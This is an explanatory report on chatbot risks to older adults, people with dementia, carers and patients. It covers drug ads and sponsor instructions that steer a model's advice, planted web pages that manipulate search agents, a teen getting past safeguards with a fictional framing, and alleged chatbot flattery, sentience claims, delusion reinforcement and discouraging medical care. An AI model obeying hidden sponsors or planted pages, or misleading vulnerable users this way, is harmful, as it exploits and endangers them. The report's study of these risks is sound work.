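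Existing moderation systems, which screen messages for dangerous content, caught between 5.7% and 38.0% of the unsafe prompts. They missed most of the prompts because few contain anything openly harmful. After Fan and colleagues trained one of these systems, Meta's Llama Guard 3, on their own data, it caught 96.3%, up from 35.6%.

They also wrote a policy for a moderation model that can apply rules written in plain language. When this model detects a risk, it writes guidance on how to respond, and the system gives the chatbot that guidance as a hidden instruction. This produced the large gains in the last column of the table. But the guidance came from the same list of risks that the researchers used for scoring, so the chatbots may have scored higher partly because their instructions covered what was being scored.

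Under the policy, a chatbot should take extra care when someone who shows signs of cognitive impairment asks for help with a financial, medical or legal decision. It should also avoid quizzing people on their memory or arguing with them about reality, which is good dementia care. If a widow with dementia asks when her husband will be home, telling her again that he is dead does not help her, and the chatbot can ask her about him instead. But this does not justify a chatbot lying about being an AI.

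### How real the test prompts are

People wrote only 500 of the prompts, ten for each type of risk. A language model generated 10,000 more based on these, and GPT-5.1 kept those that showed a subtle risk to older people, leaving 3,249. Sixty crowd workers later judged a sample of prompts and replies, and their majority view agreed well with the benchmark's labels. The workers were not selected for being older or for being clinicians, and Fan and colleagues suggest that future versions include ratings from older adults.

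Each prompt is also a single message, so the test would miss the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, whose questions are each reasonable but become dangerous through repetition. The team also did not send the models the same requests from younger users, so the scores do not show how much the risk differs between older and younger users.

The bigger problem is how the benchmark treats age. A prompt counts as unsafe if the user is recognisably an older adult and the request matches one of the risks but mentions no precautions. A chatbot that followed this rule would lecture a 72-year-old retired electrician about falls if he asked about a ceiling light. Fan and colleagues recognise the danger and advise developers to treat age as one cue among several and to avoid patronising language, but their labelling rule encourages the opposite. A better test would describe the user's poor balance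 or failing memory and leave out their age.

### What carers get when they ask

Chatbots give much of their information about dementia to carers instead of patients. In November 2026, OpenAI and several charities, including the Alzheimer's Association, were running free ChatGPT workshops for carers in five US cities, according to Newsroom America.

In *One Question, Four Voices* (CSCW 2026), Ni, Park and colleagues compared answers to 85 questions that carers had posted on an Alzheimer's forum in 2023. The answers came from other carers on the forum, four doctors, GPT-4, and CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that first looked up similar forum discussions.

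GPT-4's answers were about 180 words longer than the doctors' and more repetitive. GPT-4 averaged about 0.88 for encouragement and validation on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for the other carers. For useful information, GPT-4 and CareGPT both scored above 0.92, similar to the doctors (0.93) and much higher than the carers (0.69). The carers shared personal stories and covered more topics, including money and legal matters. One asked whether the poster had financial power of attorney, which is legal authority to manage the patient's money. Access to 300,000 forum comments barely changed the way CareGPT wrote.

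These scores describe how the answers read, not whether they were correct. Another language model produced the ratings, which agreed closely with human ratings on a subset of 15 questions. Ni and colleagues did not ask carers which answers had helped, and GPT-4 is now an old model. For impaired patients, the most important finding is that the chatbots' formal tone closely resembled the doctors'. The researchers had told both to imagine themselves in an office with the carer, which may explain some of the similarity, but a patient inclined to defer to doctors could easily defer to a chatbot that sounds like one. Someone with a failing memory may also forget the first instruction before the end of such a long answer.

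Carers can be vulnerable too. In *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025), family carers tried a chatbot called Carey and often started conversations when they felt low and wanted reassurance. One wrote that they were afraid their wife was going to die. A carer who shares a tablet with the patient needs some privacy for messages like this.

### Consent, and what a carer should see

A person diagnosed with dementia may still be able to agree to use a chatbot. Under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales, people can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. The law presumes that adults can do this, and an unwise choice does not prove otherwise. Capacity also depends on the decision, so the same person may be able to choose whom to talk to in the evening but unable to judge an offer for their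 house.

Someone who can remember the information only briefly may still be able to make a decision. This works well for a one-off decision such as a blood test, but less well for a chatbot, which the person may keep using for months after forgetting what they agreed to. A tick-box at sign-up is therefore poor evidence of consent. It would be better to ask again from time to time, in one short sentence, and to accept a "no" even if the person said "yes" last month.

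People in the early stages of dementia can also say what they want from these products. *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Dementia Resilience Building Activities* describes workshops with 39 members of online dementia support groups, who saw uses for AI in staying well, keeping up social connections and finding purpose, but had worries about each use. The early stages are the right time to ask people whom they would trust to read their conversations later on.

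A carer's access to a patient's chats protects the patient when it reveals a danger that the patient cannot see or remember. A daughter who learned that her mother had asked about the same tablet three times in one evening could ring her before she took a third dose. With the same access, Wongbandue's wife might have been able to show him that the invitation came from a chatbot.

The same access can do harm. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease may want to ask about sex, about leaving her husband, or about whether her son is allowed to use her bank card. If her son reads everything she writes, she will probably stop asking, and if he is stealing from her, he will know that she suspects him. Authority over her money should not entitle him to read what she writes about her marriage, and whoever set up the phone should not get access automatically. GrandGuard's editable rules raise a similar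 concern because they would let a care home restrict what residents can ask about their own finances.

Carers often do not want full control. According to *AI-Care*, those who help from a distance want tools that the patient can use independently, with the carer in a supportive role. Anne Marie Piper, who led an earlier study of carers at Northwestern University, found that existing email and social media made this difficult. Newswise reported that she wanted people to stay independent online and said it was hard to help them without reducing their access.

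For most patients, sending alerts to someone they choose would be better than sharing transcripts. While she is still able to choose, the patient would name a person and a few events that person should hear about, such as repeated questions about a dose, a plan to send money, or a trip to meet someone she knows only from a chat. Everything else would stay private. Alerts would miss some dangers, and false alarms would needlessly reveal some private information, so a patient with severely impaired judgement may need closer supervision. Even then, each time she opens the chatbot, it should tell her who can read the conversation, because she may not remember.

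## Advertising, clinics and other interests that steer health advice

Families are not the only outsiders with an interest in what a patient asks a chatbot. Drug companies and private clinics want customers, and the company that runs the chatbot wants revenue and no lawsuits. These interests can reach a patient in four ways:

- a seller pays for an advertisement, and the model reads it along with the patient's question;
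- a seller publishes a web page, and the chatbot finds it and uses it as a source;
- the developer makes the chatbot cautious in ways that protect the developer;
- a company uses what the patient has disclosed to decide what to sell them, and when.

A remedy for one of these interests may do nothing about the others. Labelling advertisements does not help if the chatbot cites a clinic's sales page as a source, and a chatbot without advertising may still give advice shaped by its developer's fear of being sued.

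### Drug advertisements that the model can read

A language model's answer depends on all the text it is given, so an advertisement in that text can change the advice even if no one tells the model to promote the product. If the ad says a heart drug keeps people out of hospital, the model becomes more likely to mention that drug.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient and treatment options in each case were the same with and without the ad. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the ad and 35% without it.

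The effect varied widely between developers. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss doctor's summary of the paper, reports an increase of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and drug, the rate of choosing the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%. The ads only described the product and did not ask the model to recommend it.

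The team analysed 258,559 responses to only 33 cases, with about 650 responses for each pairing of a model and a case. This repetition makes the results precise for those cases but does not show how ads would affect advice about other illnesses.

A patient would have had trouble noticing the influence. The models' stated confidence did not change, and in a subset of free-text responses, only 29.9% mentioned the ad. The rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. Some overlap is unavoidable, because anyone who recommends a drug will mention its benefits.

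The ads mostly shifted the choice among treatments that were all medically acceptable. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly worse drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but an acceptable drug can still be a bad choice for a particular patient. If two drugs work equally well and the advertised one costs ten times as much, a patient without insurance may start skipping doses. Heavy advertising is also an unreliable sign of quality. Harvard Health's *Rating the drugs in drug ads* describes a study of 73 of the most advertised drugs in the United States. Only about one in four had a high therapeutic value compared with existing treatments.

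Commercial influence can reach a model even without ads, because some brands appear far more often than others in the text it learns from. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports a study in which five models favoured familiar brands over other products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices substantially increased spending on medicines.

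Omar and colleagues did not compare vulnerable patients with others, so their experiment does not show whether the risk differs between the two groups. They also did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected what patients took or what doctors prescribed.

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

A company that builds a service on a language model can also give the model standing instructions to favour a sponsor, which users normally can't see. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on such instructions with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

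In the main test, each model acted as a travel assistant for a website with airline sponsors. It could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or another airline's flight on a similar schedule for $500–700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. When the researchers added a short request to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rates fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models.

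This is harder than the title suggests. The request included instructions for how to choose, as well as a request for a table. That works for flights, where most people know they want a low price and a reasonable schedule. But a patient comparing two blood thinners may not know which differences matter, and the cheapest acceptable drug may not be the best one for them.

In a more harmful test case, the standing instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer small short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues did not test the comparison request in this case. They argue that it would be of little use because someone in such trouble is in no position to shop around.

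These rates may be slightly too high because a reply counted as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against such loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and estimated that this error affected fewer than 2%. The bigger limitation for health is that they tested no medical products. A chatbot might be more careful about an unproven cancer treatment than about a loan, but a frightened patient would be just as unlikely to ask for a comparison table.

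Instructing GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its rate of sponsored flight recommendations from 45% to 26%, whereas the user's request for a comparison reduced it to zero. But a patient who doesn't know about the sponsorship has no reason to ask for one, so the company still has to prevent the problem.

### Whether real advertisements work this way

Both experiments put the commercial message in the model's input. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised instead that ads would appear below the answer, clearly labelled, and would not influence the answer. The company also said it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health and mental health, or to users it believed to be under 18.

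OpenAI has changed its advertising rules several times since then, so these original promises may not match the rules now in force. The pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to Maier and colleagues. In May 2025, Google extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.

The *Lancet Digital Health* experiment shows what could happen if ads reached the model, either because a company never separated the two or because the separation failed. It does not describe the product of a company that does keep them apart. Even a careful company may find complete separation difficult. If a user asks about an ad they have just seen, the model needs the ad's content to answer. A chatbot that searches the web may also take in promotional text from the pages it finds.

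The experiments also leave out the usual effect of advertising, which is to influence the person who sees it. A patient might read a balanced answer about back pain and then see an ad for a private clinic underneath. The answer would be the same with or without the ad, so a test of the answers alone would not detect a problem. But the patient might still book an appointment because the clinic seemed to be part of the advice.

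A rule against ads near health topics should prevent this, provided the system recognises the topic. It would probably recognise a question about chemotherapy, but it might miss the connection to health when a man whose wife has just died asks for recipes that serve one person.

### Clinics that write pages to be found

Sellers can also influence a chatbot without paying the company that runs it. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search query and receives a ranked list of pages with short summaries. It reads some of the pages and writes an answer with links to its sources.

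A clinic that wants to be among those sources can write a page around a question patients ask, such as "Can stem cells help with cerebral palsy?" It puts the question in the title, answers it in the first paragraph and adds scientific terms and references. Designing pages to rank highly in search results is called search engine optimisation. A health authority may have no page on that exact question because it does not offer the treatment, so the clinic's page can be the closest match.

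Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada tested how often chatbots cite such pages. They asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, and ran the questions from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 23.4% of the links led to for-profit businesses selling treatments, an average of about two per answer. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, and governments and other public institutions for only 3.7%.

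The chatbots differed enormously:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit sellers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

This wide range suggests that developers have a good deal of control over which sources their chatbots use. It does not show that Grok is the safest choice overall, because the Grok models gave some of the most concerning replies in the tests with simulated psychiatric patients.

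Some of the sellers did not offer stem cells. About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a controversial therapy for autistic people that the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in related searches. That is plausible, but a clinic might also write such a page because its clients' parents keep asking about stem cells.

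The study counted links and did not assess the advice itself. An answer can cite a clinic for a basic fact and still explain that the treatment is unproven. The questions mentioned stem cells by name, so sellers' pages were more likely to appear than if a parent had asked what helps with cerebral palsy. But a link in a chatbot's answer gives the clinic some of the credibility of a reference. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, said many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating these conditions.

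Parents of disabled children and patients who have run out of treatments are especially exposed. Suppose a boy has severe cerebral palsy and his doctors have told his mother that nothing will repair the damage to his brain. She asks a chatbot about stem cells. The chatbot describes the research as promising but early, and links to a clinic that says it has treated "hundreds of children". The clinic offers a chance of a cure, and she has no comparable treatment to weigh it against. She may also feel that refusing to try it would be failing her son. A parent whose child had an ear infection would have much less reason to trust such a clinic, because an ordinary treatment exists.

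If she paid for an unproven treatment because of that desperation, this would meet the conditions for exploitation in effect. The clinic would profit, and the chatbot would have helped it reach her. The study did not follow any patients or parents, so it does not show how often this happens.

### Planted claims and false agreement

The clinics in the stem cell study wrote under their own names. A less scrupulous seller could publish several pages that appear to come from unrelated sources and all recommend the same product. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this tactic on 13 models.

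The researchers wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they replaced the top one or top three real search results with fake pages promoting a particular product or service. The attack counted as successful if the model's final answer recommended that product or service. The success rate averaged 13.4%. It was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (zero) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.8%), and highest for Gemini 3 Flash (31.4%).

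Hiding text in a page where only the model would read it rarely worked, but imitating trustworthy evidence worked much better. A single page posing as an official institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average, and three seemingly independent pages that agreed with each other succeeded in 24.8%. The most effective method, at 37.2%, was a chain in which a review cited the fake institution and a forum post cited both.

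Agreement between separate sources had more effect than repeating the same page. With Gemini 3 Flash, increasing the number of agreeing sources from one to three raised the success rate from 39% to 77%, while repetition made little difference. Trusting independent sources that agree is normally sensible, but a seller can fake that independence at little cost by publishing three web pages.

In 15% of the failed attacks that used a citation chain, the answer didn't recommend the product but still moved substantially towards the seller's claim. A patient who read such an answer could believe that a worthless supplement was a reasonable option.

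The experiment assumed that the seller had already got the fake pages to the top of the search results, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens to real users. Law and consumer technology were the most vulnerable topics on average, so the overall figures may overstate the risk for health questions.

An instruction to check sources carefully reduced the success rate for all three models tested with it. The rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models can also be too suspicious. In a separate test about software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine product in 8 of 10 cases when there was no attack. A health chatbot that behaved like this might tell a patient that a real new treatment was a scam.

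Chen, Ren and colleagues also warn that cheaper models may give users weaker protection without telling them. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the planted product in 12.5% of cases, while the larger Sonnet 4.6 never did. However, GPT-5.4-mini resisted well despite being a small model. Weaker protection in cheaper models matters for patients who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor, since they are probably more likely to use a free version.

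### Advice shaped by the developer's fear of being sued

A developer can steer health advice without selling anything. If a chatbot recommends a drug and the patient has a bad reaction, the patient may sue the developer. If it recommends an unnecessary blood test, the patient or an insurer pays, and the developer is unlikely to hear about it. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to make its chatbot cautious about drugs but not about tests.

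Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied a chatbot with this pattern at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, the hospital began randomly giving some outpatients access to the chatbot when they booked an appointment online, on average about a day before the visit. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits over a month, and both groups of patients saw the same doctors. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had access.

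The chatbot usually brought up drugs and tests itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11.4% of their messages and tests in 8.5%, but the chatbot raised medicines in 58.9% of its replies and tests in 58.2%. It also treated the two very differently:

| Topic of the reply | Included a caution | Recommended without any caution |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 90.8% | 3.8% |
| Antibiotics | 87.6% | 7.8% |
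| Diagnostic tests | 3.3% | 94.5% |

Patients' later care changed in the same direction. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%. It increased the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. These figures include the many patients who never opened the chatbot. If access affected only those who used it, dividing by the 17% of visits with actual use gives the effect on users:

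4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 points fewer prescriptions

2.7 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 16 points more tests

Because the hospital assigned access at random, the study shows that the chatbot caused these changes. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input, which suggests that patients told their doctors what the chatbot had advised. Total spending did not change. Some of the increase in testing seems to have lasted for months after the experiment, but the reduction in prescribing faded.

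The reason for the chatbot's advice is less certain than the effects of that advice. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety rules that also limit developers' legal exposure, and note that one stated aim of OpenAI's published guidelines is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. But the researchers did not compare chatbots with and without such rules. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause, which doctors often need tests to find. Warning people not to treat themselves with antibiotics is also good medical advice, whatever the developer's motive.

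The patients may not have been worse off. Chinese hospitals often prescribe too much and depend on income from the services they provide, so the chatbot may have counteracted the hospitals' own commercial interest. The researchers found no evidence of worse health in the short term, but they could not tell how many of the missing prescriptions had been necessary. In a small survey with a 13% response rate, patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

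The same bias could harm some patients more than others. A man with health anxiety may get another scan, which may find another harmless abnormality for him to worry about. A woman with a serious infection may hesitate to take an antibiotic she needs because the chatbot warned her about it. The study did not report results for such patients, and the people who chose to use the chatbot were more often young and employed, so the average effect may be a poor guide to the effect on frail patients.

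### Selling to patients on the basis of what they disclose

Patients tell chatbots things that sellers would pay to know, for example that they have stopped sleeping or that their last treatment failed. A company can profit from this information without changing the chatbot's answers, by using it to choose which ads to show and when. Gross and van Kolfschooten (2026), in *Advertising to the distressed*, call this the commodification of mental health data.

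OpenAI promised in January not to share conversations with advertisers, but this prevents only some of the harm because the company can still match ads to conversations itself. For example, a seller of sleep remedies could ask to reach people interested in sleep, and the company could find them without sharing any messages. If an ad appears only to people who have discussed insomnia, anyone who clicks on it reveals something about their health to the seller.

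Suppose a widow tells a chatbot every night for a month that she cannot sleep. At three in the morning, after her most desperate message, she sees an ad for an expensive supplement subscription. She might have ignored it at noon, but now she subscribes. The seller has profited from her exhaustion and grief, even though the chatbot's own advice about sleep was sound. The European Union's examples of what its AI Act forbids include a related case, a chatbot that sells costly products to disabled users.

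Personal details can also affect the recommendation itself. When Maier and colleagues varied how much money the user had, GPT-3.5-turbo recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 10–15% of trials for users with $500 and in 88–93% for users with $200,000. The sponsor's commission made almost no difference. Adjusting to the user's circumstances protected poorer people in this test, but the payday loan results show that it does not always do so.

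None of this proves that any company currently uses patients' disclosures to sell to them when they are most vulnerable. The best evidence would be a record of which ads appeared after which messages and who bought something as a result. Chatbot companies and advertisers hold that information.

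## Harm recorded so far and what it proves

Most of the experiments on chatbots use simulated patients, who cannot get ill or recover, so these experiments do not show what happens to real people. Lawsuits, news reports and medical journals describe people who came to serious harm after talking to a chatbot. In most of these cases there is little doubt that the harm happened, but it is much harder to establish that the chatbot caused it.

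### What each kind of evidence can show

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence of cause to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a lawsuit | What the plaintiff believes happened, sometimes with chat logs | Lawyers choose the extracts to win a case |
| Press report | That an event took place, and how relatives and the company explain it | Reporters look for striking cases |
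| Clinical case report | One patient's diagnosis, test results and recovery | The doctors may never see the conversation |
| Case series | What several cases have in common | It leaves out people who used a chatbot and stayed well |
| Company data | How often signs of a crisis appear among millions of users | The company chooses the definitions and outsiders cannot check them |
| Controlled study | Whether the chatbot changed an outcome on average | Most are short and exclude the most fragile patients |

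The order is only a guide. A complaint that reproduces a long chat log can be better evidence of what a chatbot wrote than a medical report by doctors who never saw the chat. But neither can show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many people had a similar conversation and were not harmed.

### The man poisoned by bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for treatment. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

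A man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. He recovered during three weeks in hospital.

The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide made the man ill, but the evidence about ChatGPT's role is weaker because the doctors never saw his conversation with it. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer. It said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. That answer might have been fine for someone asking about cleaning products.

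The man had studied nutrition at college and thought of the experiment himself. Nothing in the report suggests that he was unusually easy to influence beforehand, so this looks like a dangerous misunderstanding rather than exploitation in effect.

### Scott Winters and the clots in his lungs

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. He alleges that when he had repeated dizzy spells in 2025, GPT-4o advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. When he later asked about tenderness in his groin, it told him this was probably not dangerous, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism.

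Clots in the lungs usually start in a vein in the leg or pelvis, and keeping still makes them more likely. The alleged advice could therefore have harmed Winters by helping the clots to form as well as by delaying treatment. The reply about his groin can explain a delay of only about a day. But in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers, Winters said that ChatGPT had wrongly explained away serious symptoms for six weeks. His doctors thought that his lack of movement probably caused the embolism, but he might have rested even without the advice, as dizzy people often do.

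Winters also alleges that ChatGPT stopped advising him to see a doctor as the months went by and used religious language to keep him engaged. One reply was "Even this is under God's watch." After he left hospital, it allegedly urged him to skip the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. If the full logs confirm this advice, it would be harder to excuse than the earlier replies, because doctors had identified the danger by then.

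OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. That is true, but Winters does not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. In a California negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

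Winters is seeking damages and an order that would make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. He also wants the court to halt OpenAI's health product until outside auditors have checked it. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* described the suit as the first known attempt to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice. That description depends on what counts as medical advice, because the family of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose, had sued OpenAI in May over what ChatGPT told him about drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reported OpenAI's reply that Nelson had used a version that was no longer available.

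### Two lawsuits over treatment advice

Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman living in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and had lost her job. In 2025 she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week. The chatbot allegedly helped her reduce lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures, from 400 mg towards zero, and reassured her about warning signs. She died in February 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Her parents sued OpenAI in October. They accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

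People who take their epilepsy drugs as prescribed also die suddenly, roughly one adult patient in a thousand each year, so nobody can be certain that the change in dose killed her. But uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor, and stopping a drug that prevents them makes them more likely. The medical link is therefore stronger than in most of the lawsuits. The main question is how much ChatGPT influenced her decision. A lonely person who consults a chatbot 200 times a day is probably easier to influence than someone who would mention the plan to a friend. Her epilepsy also made the advice dangerous, since it would have been harmless to a person without the condition.

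CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on another lawsuit, involving a man who asked ChatGPT about treatment for his mental health. He alleges that it gave him unlicensed medical advice that led to a crisis. Cause is harder to prove here because he was already struggling when he asked for advice and might have got worse without it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

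Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

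The parents allege, based on the chat logs, that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information that helped him act on them and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 response, it argued that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had got around safeguards by pretending he was writing about a fictional character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times.

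Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still write something dangerous in between. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but they also made him more vulnerable to a harmful reply, so they do not settle what caused his death. He had other troubles too, including a worsening bowel disease that had led him to move to online schooling.

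The case is ongoing. The court will have the conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case did not have, but even a complete log cannot show what he would have done without those conversations.

### What the growing number of lawsuits means

California's courts have grouped many of the claims against ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding, which mostly concerns psychosis, according to Tech Observer. This lets one judge handle questions the cases share, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to them.

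Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

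The number of lawsuits can rise without a rise in harm, because publicity brings lawyers new clients. Two organisations, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, are behind many of the private suits, and their complaints share wording. In a complaint over the death of a teenager named Amaurie, quoted by Fortune (2025), the lawyers blame OpenAI's "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". The same phrase appears in the complaint that Tech Justice Law (2025) published in the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who developed delusions. The events described in each case may still have happened, but the repeated explanation comes from the lawyers and is not independent evidence.

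### What doctors have reported about delusions

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. By August 2025 he had received many emails from users and their relatives describing such delusions. Journalists began calling the phenomenon "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Several psychiatrists dislike the term because most reports describe delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis often involves.

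*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed published cases. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her she was not crazy. But she had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions resolved after treatment in hospital. They returned three months later, when she had stopped her antipsychotic drug, restarted the stimulant and was still using chatbots heavily.

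Hers was not the only case. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, reported in 2025 that he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms linked to long chatbot use, most of them young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. These people came forward because they believed they had been harmed, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary users.

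Health records avoid that problem because patients do not have to volunteer. In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is 0.07% of the patients, but it is not an estimate of risk. Clinicians seldom asked about chatbots, so they must have missed some cases. Also, a note that a patient talked to ChatGPT about a delusion does not prove that ChatGPT made it worse.

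### Whether chatbots cause, worsen or accompany illness

A chatbot causes an illness if the person would have stayed well without it. It worsens an illness if the person was already ill, or becoming ill, and the conversations made the episode more severe or longer. If the person would have become just as ill anyway, the chatbot use only coincides with the illness. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their day, including radio and television, so we should expect some delusions about chatbots even if chatbots are harmless.

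Several plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT caused their first mental illness. Brooks had no earlier mental illness, according to his complaint, and had used ChatGPT for nearly two years before his delusions began in May 2025. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) describes a Wisconsin man with no previous diagnosis who spent more than 60 days in hospital. The lack of a history does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, because nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode. Coincidence is less likely for Brooks than for a man of 22, since he was in his late forties and most first episodes happen earlier. His delusions also began after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update, which it did by the end of April, and this suggests that the update was not the only cause.

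Other plaintiffs were already ill. Harrison Dupré reported in *Reality Break* that John Jacquez had managed a mental illness for years before ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. His stable years give some idea of how he might have done without the chatbot, although people also relapse for no obvious reason.

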